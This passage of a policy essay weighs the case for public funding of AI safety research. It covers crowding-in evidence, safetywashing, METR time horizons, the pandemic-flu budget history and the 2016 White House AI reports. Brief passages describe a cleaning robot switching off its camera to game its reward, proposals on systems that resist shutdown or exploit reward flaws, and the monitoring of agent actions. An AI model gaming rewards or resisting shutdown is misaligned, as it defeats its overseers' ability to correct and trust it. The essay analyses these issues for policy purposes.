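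*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) estimates how government-funded research affects privately funded research, using data on industries across the OECD countries and on individual French firms. Governments raise military research budgets mostly for military reasons, as many did after 2001, so the increases depend little on which industries were about to do well. The paper therefore uses predicted changes in defence research to isolate the effect of public money. A 10% increase in government-funded research in an industry or firm led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research there. The think tank ITIF (2019) gives the figure for defence research alone as 4.3%.

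The amount of money these percentages represent depends on how much companies and the government already spend. If companies in an industry spend 300 on research and the government spends 100, another 10 of public money brings in 15 to 18 of private money. If the companies spend only 50, the same 10 brings in 2.5 to 3. The percentages cannot be applied to AI safety, because private spending on AI is so much larger than public spending on safety that they would imply absurdly large returns.

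Another problem with applying these results to AI is that neither study separates research that makes a product safer from research that makes it more powerful. In medicine, extra private research is nearly always welcome. But if a safety grant leads an AI company to do more research of every kind, most of the extra work may go into capabilities, and crowding in could then do more harm than crowding out.

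Public money can also go to higher salaries instead of more research. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that much of the increase in American federal research spending raised the pay of scientists, because their number could not grow quickly. AI safety had only about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, so a sudden increase in funding could have the same effect. Paying for doctoral students or computing time would reduce this problem.

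Charities provide most of the visible money for AI safety, so displacing donations may matter more than displacing company spending. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 American charities in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011). They found that government grants displaced private donations by about 75%, mainly because charities that received a grant put less effort into raising money. At that rate, a $100 grant adds only $25 to a charity's budget. But AI safety depends on a handful of large donors who choose projects themselves, and they would probably move their money to other safety work if a government took over a project. The field would then keep most of the money, though the charity that received the grant might not.

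On this evidence, public funding usually adds to total research. A government can still waste money by paying companies for work they had already planned, as in the earlier example of the firm that valued a study at more than its cost.

### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Some critics within the field worry that safety research speeds up the technology it is supposed to make safe. Suppose a company holds back an AI office assistant because it deletes the wrong files once a week. Researchers cut these errors to one a year, and the company releases the assistant to millions of users. If the researchers fixed only the common errors and left a rare, disastrous one, their work has put more people at risk. A company can also improve its reputation by presenting ordinary product improvements as safety research.

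Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested part of this argument. They use "safetywashing" for passing off gains in capability as gains in safety, and they asked whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests with a score) measure anything that capability benchmarks do not. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning.
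2. They put the scores on a common scale and computed the weighted combination that best separates the models, known as the first principal component. This single capability score captured about 71% of the variation between models.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the order is identical, and 0% means that the rankings are unrelated.

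To measure alignment, Ren and his co-authors used two popular tests of whether a model gives answers people prefer. In Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In MT-Bench, another AI model grades 80 conversations. The table lists the results alongside some comparisons they offer.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams | 81.5% |
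| MT-Bench and the capability score | 78.7% |
| Capability benchmarks with one another, on average | 67.5% |
| Chatbot Arena and the capability score | 62.1% |
| Level below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low | 40% |

MT-Bench scores thus correlate with general capability almost as strongly as scores on one college entrance exam correlate with scores on another. Both alignment tests also correlated about as strongly with the amount of computing used in training as with general capability. A company could train a larger model, report a better alignment score and call that progress in safety.

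The sample of models is small. If it behaves like a random sample of 26, the true correlation for MT-Bench is probably between about 57% and 90%, well above the 40% line. For Chatbot Arena the range is about 31% to 81%, so the true correlation could be below that line. A correlation also doesn't show that alignment research made the models more capable, because larger models may do better on both kinds of test regardless of safety work. The study is therefore better evidence that companies can take undeserved credit than that safety research speeds up AI.

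Many other safety benchmarks, though not all, also showed high correlations. On some, scores can even fall as models grow more capable, so it is harder to fake improvement by building a bigger model. Ren and colleagues found that intuition was a poor guide to which benchmarks had high correlations, and they recommend that designers publish the correlation for each new benchmark. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a meaningless test would also have one.

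A funder could therefore require applicants to compare their method with an ordinary model of equal capability, and pay only for improvements beyond what capability alone would bring. This would not solve the problem in the office assistant example, because even a real improvement in safety can lead a company to release a dangerous system sooner. That risk is largest for work that fixes the failures customers notice, and companies already pay for most of that work themselves.

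### Slow grants and low salaries

AI changes faster than most governments can award a grant. The NSF tries to decide on proposals within six months, and two years can pass between a president's speech and a researcher's first day of work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's November 2026 update. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and the best models now finish tasks that take a person roughly a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow during typical delays if that pace continued.

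| Delay | Number of doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month review of a proposal | 1.7 | 3 times |
| One annual budget cycle | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Two years from speech to research | 6.7 | 100 times |
| Three-year grant | 10 | 1,000 times |

Even at half the pace, tasks would become ten times longer in two years. The pace also seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Some bias is still possible, because METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

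Developers also use AI to speed up their own research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from about 1% early in the year, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. AI worked with people on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. METR then examined the company from the inside and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

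Progress has been slower on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Faisal notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. Designing evaluations is a large part of safety research, so human researchers who start work next year may still have plenty to do.

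The complaint is also about pay. The cap on ordinary salaries in the American civil service was $195,200 in 2025, and an AI lab may spend several times that on a good researcher. Low pay is one reason to expect hiring problems, and the American testing centre has had them. Some people accept less money for public service or for access to secret information, but a government cannot staff a large institute by assuming that everyone will.

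Neither problem affects all public funding equally. The British taskforce became an institute within seven months because the government did not wait for a normal round of grants. A government can also give money to an outside body that sets its own salaries and decides on small grants within weeks. Slow grants still suit long-term work, such as training researchers, building computing facilities and studying questions that do not depend on one model. A three-year grant to test one model's abilities makes little sense when developers will have replaced the model before the first paper appears.

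If AI systems take over more of the research, salaries will matter less and computing time more. In Anthropic's sample week in July 2026, 12% of the computing used for AI-run research went to safety, compared with 6% of all research computing. A government could buy computing time for university researchers without changing its pay scales, although the researchers would also need access to models as good as those the companies use.

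### Regulation or a halt

Other critics think that research cannot keep up and that governments should slow AI development. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks a rapid takeover of AI research by AI would probably kill everyone, and points out that governments could stop the labs. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked leading developers to coordinate on a slower pace, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

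Suppose researchers need four years to develop a reliable test for deception in AI systems, and a model dangerous enough to need it is four years away. If AI development then doubles in speed, the model is two years away, but the test still takes four. A government can't count on closing that gap by spending more. Doubling the budget rarely halves the time, because experiments build on earlier ones and new researchers need training. Regulation that returned AI development to its earlier pace would give researchers the four years they need.

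This is a good argument for regulation, but regulators need much of the same research. A law against releasing models with certain dangerous abilities can't be enforced without a way to detect those abilities. An agreement to slow down requires each side to verify what the other is doing. Anthropic proposed three measurements for this purpose: how much of its research is led by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

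Anthropic screens every action on its main internal platform before an agent carries it out. In August 2026 the screening covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions got through. To estimate that, someone would have to plant harmful actions, count how many the screening catches, and check whether real failures resemble the planted ones. A regulator would want people outside the company to do this work.

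Funding can also become an excuse not to regulate. A minister who announces £100 million for research can show the public some action while avoiding a dispute with the industry, and the sum is a fraction of what strict rules might cost the companies. Those who favour a halt are right to object when research is a substitute for rules. Their argument against funding in general is much weaker, because cancelling a research programme would not make a halt more likely, and a halt without research would only postpone the danger.

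### Doubts about the risk, and rivals abroad

Sceptics think that forecasts of dangerous AI rely too heavily on tests with clear right answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such forecasts with internal data from Google and OpenAI. The real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time were about nine minutes long at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, or about six and nine hours. Forecasts from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI, were more than 100 times as long as the real figures.

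The comparison is a reason not to treat a benchmark as a measure of what AI can do in an office. Faisal notes that OpenAI has reported the same gap. The comparison is weaker evidence about danger, because finding a flaw in software is close to the kind of checkable task AI does best, and an attacker can discard nine failed attempts and use the tenth. Naam's figures also weaken the complaint that governments are too slow, because a longer wait for dangerous systems would give grants more time to produce results.

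In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think society will have time to adapt. They still want governments to fund research on AI's risks because those risks are uncertain, with more attention to how people use AI and less to what it can do in a laboratory. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards open-ended tasks and said much more work was needed.

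Someone nearly certain that no catastrophe will happen has a stronger case against funding, but such low estimates of the risk are hard to defend when experts disagree so widely. To reject the $10 billion budget in the previous section, a sceptic has to believe either that the risk is below the break-even figure of one in 65,000 or, more plausibly, that research would hardly reduce it.

Other opponents fear that work on safety will make their country lose its lead. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. On this view, researchers and chips used for safety can't be used to build better models, while rivals abroad continue to build theirs.

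Safety funding is too small to seriously weaken a country's position against its rivals, since governments' safety institutes receive a tiny fraction of what developers are investing in data centres. A university grant for testing models does not slow a country's companies, as strict regulation might. Rivals can copy what the researchers publish, and Moretti and colleagues found that public research money in one country raises private research in the same industry in others. If a rival copies a method that keeps models from helping terrorists, both countries are safer. The concern is more reasonable for safety research that also makes models more capable, and a funder could ask researchers to delay or limit publication of those results.

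### Political control of research

President Dwight Eisenhower warned in his farewell address of January 1961 that federal money could come to dominate the country's scholars. A professor who needs a grant every few years has a reason to avoid conclusions that would annoy the people who award it. In AI safety, a government may prefer to hear that a national company's model is safe if it is courting investment, or that the model is dangerous if it wants new powers over the industry.

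In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall describes another way money can distort a field. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" popular in the 1980s with the idea of tiny machines that build objects atom by atom. The US government started a large nanotechnology programme in 2000. Hall argues that chemists and materials scientists relabelled their existing work to win the money, then disparaged Drexler's idea to protect their share. Drexler's critics, including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, had scientific reasons for thinking such machines impossible, so Hall's account is not the only possible one. Relabelling is still an obvious danger in AI safety because the field's boundaries are vague, and established computer science departments would have an advantage in any large competition for grants.

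Government priorities can also change suddenly. In April 2025 the NSF cancelled hundreds of grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation, because they no longer matched the agency's aims. Some AI safety researchers may respond by choosing topics that seem unlikely to lose funding under any government.

Private funders steer research too. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the charitable money forecast for 2026, so its judgement about which approaches are promising shapes the field. Companies control access to their models, and that control can limit what a published report includes, as Anthropic's redactions show. Government money can make researchers more independent if it gives them an alternative to these funders, but if it replaces them, researchers will still depend on one dominant funder.

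Rules can limit political interference in research funding. British law has recognised since 2017 that scientists, through peer review, are best placed to choose between research proposals. A government can also commit the money for several years, divide it among several agencies and guarantee researchers the right to publish. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a useful model because METR could disclose that the company had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. A public grant could give researchers the same right if the funding agency removes evidence. A government determined to interfere can still abolish the agency or change the law, but these protections make interference slower and easier to see.

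### Which objections apply to all funding

Public funding in any form would be unjustified if the research addressed only negligible risks, if all useful safety research made AI more dangerous overall by making it more capable, or if every public dollar displaced a private one. The studies of medicine and defence make complete displacement unlikely, although neither covers AI. No comparable evidence settles whether the first two conditions hold, but each would have to hold for nearly the whole field to justify spending nothing, and neither clearly applies to research on evaluation.

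The remaining objections are to particular forms of funding. People who want companies to pay can support a levy that finances public research. Slow decisions and low salaries are reasons not to rely on ordinary grants and civil-service posts for urgent work, and fear of political control is a reason not to let ministers choose projects. Supporters of regulation object to funding that replaces rules, and fear of foreign competition applies mainly to research that rivals could use to build stronger models. A programme could meet most of these objections if it drew on a levy, worked through a body independent of ministers, and concentrated on tests, training and computing time for researchers outside the companies. It would still have to find enough good projects, and the companies would still decide how much access to their models those researchers get unless a law required it.

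## Do leaders' statements lead to spending? Evidence from other policy areas

A government can accept the case for funding a field and still provide no money for it. Political scientists have compared leaders' statements with budgets in health, defence, crime, the environment and space, where both go back decades. Their research doesn't cover AI, but it gives a rough idea of how often money follows a leader's statements and what usually has to happen first.

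### Why attention and money part

A prime minister can give a speech about a new danger one day and drop the subject the next without anyone else's agreement, but a budget takes most of a year. Officials start from last year's figures because they have no time to reconsider every programme, and anyone who wants a new item must persuade a department, a finance ministry and a legislature. *Representation, Agendas and Institutions* (Bevan and Jennings, 2014) uses the word "friction" for the organisational and mental difficulty of changing a decision.

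John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains how government comes to act on an issue. Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in health and transport in the late 1970s, and described three mostly separate streams: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists work on, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. Occasionally the three meet and a "policy window" opens briefly, letting people with a proposal ready attach it to a current problem. Advocates of public transport, for example, first offered it as a solution to traffic jams, then to air pollution, and then to the energy crisis. A leader's speech may open a window, but money is unlikely to follow unless somebody has a costed plan ready.

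In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and then fades. Specialists know about the problem long before the public does. Then an alarming event makes the public suddenly aware of it and enthusiastic about solving it. As people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, some grow discouraged or bored, and attention moves to another issue. Downs's main example was the environment. Agencies founded during the period of enthusiasm often outlast it. The US Environmental Protection Agency opened in December 1970, eight months after the first Earth Day, and still exists.

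Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner applied similar reasoning to budgets. Leaders can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave most programmes to specialists, who adjust them slightly each year. Meanwhile a neglected problem may grow, and when leaders notice it, they try to make up for years of neglect all at once. NASA's budget is an example. President John F. Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to pay for a moon landing, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit. The agency's yearly spending rose from about $0.7 billion in fiscal 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, then fell to little more than half that by the mid-1970s.

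*A general empirical law of public budgets* (2009), by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, reports the same pattern of many small changes and a few very large ones in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. The sizes of the changes follow a power function, in which the share of changes larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). If α were 2, one in 25 of the changes above 5% would also be above 25%, compared with about one in 550,000 on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (2020), by Fatke, Breunig and Jones, warns that the usual graphical test for a power function can mislead. Even if budgets don't fit that formula exactly, they could still combine many tiny changes with a few huge ones.

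If this account is right, the typical speech changes a budget very little but a rare one changes it enormously, so the average effect across many speeches is a poor predictor of any single speech's effect.

### What follows a speech

The political scientists Alison Howard and Donna Hoffman checked which of the president's requests in every State of the Union address since 1965 Congress adopted in the following year. Congress fully enacted 23.9% of the 1,871 requests and partly enacted another 13.3%, according to Dominican University of California's *ABC News Cites Professor Howard's State of Union Studies*. The number of requests ranged from 5 in Barack Obama's 2016 address to 87 in Bill Clinton's 2000 address. The one-year limit is strict for new spending, which often takes longer.

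These figures don't show whether the speech helped. *The President's Legislative Influence from Public Appeals* (Canes-Wrone, 2001) examines whether such speeches affect spending by comparing the budget changes presidents requested with those Congress enacted. The data cover 43 domestic agencies, including the NSF and NIST, from fiscal 1958 to 1997. In 87 cases, a president promoted the agency's budget or programmes in a nationally televised speech. Canes-Wrone estimates that such an appeal brought the outcome 12 to 13 percentage points closer to the request. If a president wanted a 20% increase and Congress would otherwise have provided 5%, the appeal would have raised that to 17% or 18%.

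Presidents choose what to speak about, so simply comparing budgets with and without speeches would mislead. Canes-Wrone therefore estimated two equations together, one for the budget outcome and one for the president's decision to speak. To separate them, the method needs a variable that affects the decision to speak but does not otherwise affect how closely Congress follows the request. Canes-Wrone used the size of the agency, which is questionable because large budgets tend to change by smaller percentages, and this could bring request and outcome closer together without any speech. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval in the full sample of about half a percentage point to 26 points.

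Presidents in the study almost never publicised an unpopular proposal. Canes-Wrone had polling data for 88 of the budget decisions, and a president appealed to the public against majority opinion in only one of them. Richard Nixon promoted a larger NASA budget in 1972, when 66% of people thought the country spent too much on space. The estimated benefit therefore applies to popular requests and may not carry over to a cause that voters dislike or have never heard of.

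The form of the statement also mattered. Speeches to specialised audiences had no detectable effect on budgets. General declarations, such as "I am the environmental president", did not always correspond to anything in the president's budget, and Canes-Wrone did not count them as appeals. A leader's warning about AI at a technology conference, with no request for money, is closer to these statements than to a televised budget appeal.

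Presidents also emphasise different subjects to different audiences. Eissler's *Conditional Presidential Priorities* compared the State of the Union with the Budget Message, which presidents write mainly for policymakers, and found important differences between their agendas. The Budget Message is probably a better guide to what a president intends to fund.

Britain's closest equivalent to the State of the Union is the Speech from the Throne, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament. *Keeping party programmes on track* (Bevan, John and Jennings, 2011) sorts these speeches and the Acts of Parliament from 1911 to 2008 by topic. Topics in the speeches did carry over into law, and the link grew stronger over time under Conservative governments and weaker under Labour and others. But ministers write the speech after choosing most of their bills,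 so it mostly announces laws they already planned rather than prompting new ones. An Act also need not involve any new money.

### How often governments keep their pledges

Election pledges are firmer commitments than most speeches, and governments keep more of them than voters tend to believe. *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that entered government at least partly kept a clear majority of their pledges, and in the United States the president's party did so for over 60%.

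An earlier version of the study, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), covers slightly fewer pledges (18,743) but gives more detail. The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later check whether it had happened, so a promise to cut a tax from 20% to 15% qualified, but a promise that the government would respect families did not. They then checked laws, decrees and budgets, and classed each pledge as fully kept, partly kept or broken. When seven of them independently judged the same 40 pledges, any two agreed 93% of the time on average.

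| Pledges | At least partly kept |
|---|---|
| All pledges by governing parties | 59% |
| Their pledges to leave something as it was | 89% |
| Their pledges to change something | 56% |
| All pledges by governing parties in the UK | 86% |
| All pledges by opposition parties in Germany | 45% |

The British figure is high because all five governments in the sample were single-party majority governments. Parties in coalitions kept fewer pledges, though the prime minister's party kept more than its partners.

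The German figure shows that a pledge can be fulfilled without having caused the policy. Opposition parties could not carry out their own pledges, but nearly half were fulfilled at least in part, often because a governing party wanted the same thing or because any government would have done it. Some of the pledges that governing parties kept must also have been for policies that would have happened anyway.

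On these numbers, American presidents succeed with over 60% of their pledges but only 37% of their State of the Union requests. The gap may come from how the researchers counted. A president's party has a whole term to keep a pledge and can keep some pledges without Congress, while Howard and Hoffman counted only requests that Congress passed within a year. "Partly kept" is also a low standard for spending pledges, since a government that promised an extra £100 million and provided only £20 million might meet it.

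Political scientists also disagree about whether parties' platforms shape budgets overall. Ian Budge and Richard Hofferbert found in 1990 that most US federal spending priorities since the Second World War had closely followed the parties' platforms. *Searching for Election Effects in US Policymaking and Spending* cites both that finding and work by scholars who doubt that party control has a clear effect on budgets.

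### President Bush and pandemic influenza

In a speech at the National Institutes of Health on 1 November 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza. Officials feared that H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, would begin to spread easily between humans. The case resembles AI safety in that officials wanted money to prepare for a disaster that might never happen.

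Congress was already paying for some preparations. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) traces the funding from 2003. The administration asked for $100 million that February and got half. It received the full $100 million the following year, after the country lost half of its injectable flu vaccine because of a failure at one factory. In fiscal 2005 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had $182 million for pandemic flu. The virus reached Europe in the autumn of 2005, just after Hurricane Katrina had shown how badly prepared the United States was for disasters. The Senate voted for nearly $4 billion in pandemic flu funding at the end of September and about $8 billion in late October, days before Bush spoke.

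| Stage | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and announced sum | November 2005 | Request for $7.1 billion, including $6.7 billion for HHS over three years |
| First emergency appropriation | December 2005 | $3.8 billion |
| Second request | February 2006 | The administration asks again for $2.3 billion of the original sum |
| Awards | May 2006 | HHS signs contracts worth over $1 billion with five vaccine makers |
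| Second emergency appropriation | June 2006 | $2.3 billion |
| Regular budget for fiscal 2007 | February 2007 | HHS gets $100 million after requesting $352 million |

Congress provided $6.1 billion, or 85% of the request, within eight months. It cut the first instalment to $3.8 billion, mainly by refusing to pay for later years in advance. The appropriations laws themselves set out what HHS could do with the money, so it did not have to wait for a separate authorising act. The second law also allowed HHS to pay for work on privately owned buildings, which mattered because most of the plan for HHS aimed to expand the country's capacity to make vaccine.

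HHS appropriations for pandemic flu then fell from $5.7 billion in fiscal 2006 to $100 million in fiscal 2007. These figures exaggerate the drop, because the administration had intended the $2.3 billion appropriated in June 2006 for the following year. Counting that sum towards 2007 gives about $3.4 billion for 2006 and $2.4 billion for 2007. The more serious funding problem came when the emergency money stopped and the regular budget was supposed to replace it.

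Flu funding stalled largely because of disputes over other issues. Congress failed to agree on regular spending bills for 2007 and kept most departments at their previous funding level, so the larger sums its committees had recommended for flu never became law. In May 2007 Bush vetoed a bill containing $625 million for flu because it also set a timetable for leaving Iraq. Congress dropped the flu money from the replacement bill, after the administration had objected to treating it as emergency spending. In November Bush vetoed the main HHS spending bill, which included $764 million for flu, in a dispute over the bill's total cost. At the end of that month, two years after the speech, Congress had still not appropriated the $1.2 billion that the original plan set aside for fiscal 2008.

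The two emergency laws provided most of the programme's money, nearly $5.6 billion of the roughly $7.9 billion that HHS had budgeted for pandemic flu since 2004, according to the Congressional Budget Office report *U.S. Policy Regarding Pandemic-Influenza Vaccines*. When a different flu virus caused a pandemic in 2009, Congress passed another emergency appropriation (Congressional Research Service, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, 2009).

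Some results of the first wave of funding lasted. One of the vaccine makers built a factory in North Carolina with federal help, and in 2012 regulators approved its flu vaccine, the first in the United States grown in cells instead of eggs. In December 2006, Congress also founded BARDA, a permanent agency for developing medical countermeasures, which continued after the alarm faded, as Downs would have expected.

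### How a statement could cause spending

A leader's most direct tool is an order to officials, which can redirect work without a new appropriation. Bush told every federal agency to plan how it would keep working during a pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies usually paid for this from their general administrative accounts, so the cost does not appear in any total of flu spending. Looking only for new budget lines would therefore miss the order's effect.

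Deadlines make an order harder to ignore. The government's May 2006 plan for carrying out the flu strategy listed more than 300 tasks, most with a deadline and a responsible department. An official who misses a deadline may have to explain why to auditors or a congressional committee, and can also use the deadline to argue for more staff.

A speech can also pressure legislators through the press and the public. Ronald Reagan promoted a large income tax cut on television in July 1981, less than two days before the House of Representatives voted on it. Canes-Wrone recounts that calls supporting the cut flooded the office of Beverly Byron, a Democrat, who then voted with Reagan. The bill passed by 238 votes to 195. Canes-Wrone also cites scholars who think public appeals can backfire, because legislators who have taken a public position find it harder to compromise.

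Sometimes legislators already support the spending before a leader asks for it. Democrats had led the push for flu money in the Senate, and a request from a Republican president made it safer for Republicans who worried about the deficit to agree. A statement gives a leader's allies this political cover even if hardly any voters hear it.

Each of these routes would put a speech and new money close together in time, but the same could happen if the speech had no effect. The same event may prompt both, as when a spreading virus and a hurricane worried Congress as well as the president. The speech may announce a decision that officials have already made and costed. A leader may also pick a cause that is about to succeed in order to take the credit. Canes-Wrone tested that last possibility and found that presidents instead tended to make televised appeals for requests that would otherwise have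 done badly. But presidents can make only a limited number of televised addresses. Leaders can give interviews and conference speeches more freely, so they may well use those for easier causes.

Judging by the Senate's votes, Congress would probably have spent billions on flu even without the speech. The funding request that came with the speech probably had more influence on the amount and purpose of the spending, because it gave Congress a plan with a figure for each department. There is similar doubt about whether leaders' statements led to spending on AI, because the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 alarmed ministers, officials and legislators at about the same time, and any of them could have started a programme.

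### Four questions for each case

Records of speeches and budgets rarely show what a government would have spent if its leader had not made a statement. Readers can still use them to rule out some claims of influence and make others more plausible, mainly by asking four questions.

1. Did the statement come first? Money that officials had already requested, or that legislators had already voted for, cannot be a result of a later speech. The date to compare is that of the first request or vote for the same purpose, not that of the grant. Bush's speech came after the first flu programmes and the Senate's votes, but before Congress enacted any of the $6.1 billion.

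2. Did the leader name a sum? A figure allows others to check what happened, and it usually means that officials have done some planning. Without one, almost any later spending in the area can pass for a result. The sum may appear in a document released with the speech, as long as it covers the particular purpose and not a much wider field.

3. Was it new money? Someone who added the flu requests of November 2005 and February 2006 would count $9.4 billion, when the administration had asked for $7.1 billion and merely repeated part of it. A department that only moves money between programmes also fails this test, although the move may still change what researchers work on.

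4. Did it outlast the speaker? A programme that survives a change of leader has found support among officials, legislators or the people it pays. Bush left office in January 2009, by which time the emergency appropriations had long since ended, but BARDA and the contracts with vaccine makers continued. For leaders who are still in power the question has no answer yet, and the nearest substitute is whether the money has moved from a one-off announcement into the regular budget.

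## The United States, 2016: President Obama's interview and the White House reports

In August 2016, President Barack Obama discussed AI at the White House with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, and Scott Dadich, the editor of *Wired*. They talked for over an hour, according to Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*. On 12 October, just over three months before Obama left office, *Wired* published the conversation in an issue he guest-edited, and the White House released two reports on AI.

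### The conversation in *Wired*

Obama distinguished specialised AI, which handles particular tasks, from the general AI of science fiction, in which computers become smarter than people. In a passage quoted by the news site Inverse, he said specialised AI had been "seeping into our lives" without people noticing. He said his science advisers thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away". He had told his national security team to worry less about machines taking over than about hostile groups using AI to break into computer systems. His example was an algorithm whose only job was to get into the nuclear codes and launch missiles.

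On the longer-term risk, Obama mentioned that Elon Musk and others were worried about superintelligent machines, and he saw "some prudence" in choosing benchmarks that would show general AI approaching. He thought that if people could see it coming over three or five decades, their children or grandchildren would be able to "figure it out". He also joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord.

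Obama compared the problem to preparing for pandemics. A country cannot build a wall against a lethal flu, so it needs health systems that can detect an outbreak early and produce a vaccine quickly. He thought this approach would also help with cyberattacks and threats from AI. The comparison supports spending early, since a surveillance network is useful only if it exists before the outbreak. President Bush had requested funding when he made the same case for flu, but Obama did not name a sum for AI safety.

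Obama talked about funding for AI in general. Tech.co's *The U.S. Government Wants to Supercharge A.I. Research and Development* quotes his comparison with the moon programme, which had cost half a percent of GDP. He put the modern equivalent at $80 billion a year and guessed that the government was spending less than $1 billion on AI. He also said that society's commitment to basic research had diminished, according to an MIT News article on Robohub (2016). His main reason for wanting public money was that a technology financed only by companies might not reflect the values of a diverse society. This argument is about who shapes AI, and it would justify a large research budget even if none of the money went to preventing accidents or misuse.

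### A workshop and 161 comments

Officials had started work on the two reports months before Obama met Ito. The president's science advisers, in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), announced public workshops and a new interagency group on AI in May 2016. In June, the group ordered a plan for federal AI research.

On 28 June, OSTP and Carnegie Mellon University held a workshop in Pittsburgh on AI safety and control. According to a newsletter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016), a nonprofit that studies alignment, the speakers included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, and Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google Brain, also spoke. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published that month with Amodei as first author, used a cleaning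 robot to illustrate how AI systems go wrong. For instance, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera, and one trained on factory floors might use methods that are dangerous in an office.

Many participants wanted AI researchers to learn from engineers who build aircraft and power plants, who must produce evidence that a system is safe before anyone uses it. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, argued that AI systems were so opaque that extensive testing was the only option. He said developers should list the bad outcomes they could think of and write specialised tests for each.

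OSTP also asked for written comments and received 161. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints extracts from those that dealt with safety, and they include several direct requests for public money. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public funding could help researchers work on aligning AI with users' values early, instead of reacting after serious problems. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford named four topics that were ready for funding:

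- supervising a system when people can check only a little of its work;
- making sure a system does not resist being switched off;
- stopping a system from exploiting flaws in its reward;
- inferring what people want from how they behave.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, also asked the government to fund safety research, although it reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence. It considered losing control of AI no different from losing control of other autonomous machines. Andrew Critch of MIRI disagreed. Machine-learning researchers usually build something and see what happens, and Critch thought this would be reckless with a system that could find ways around its constraints. He wanted theory developed first.

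Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, saw no quantifiable risk of a runaway AI and thought private ventures were already ahead of the government on such questions. His example was OpenAI, then a nonprofit that said it didn't need to generate a financial return. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, so the example no longer supports his case.

### What the reports recommended

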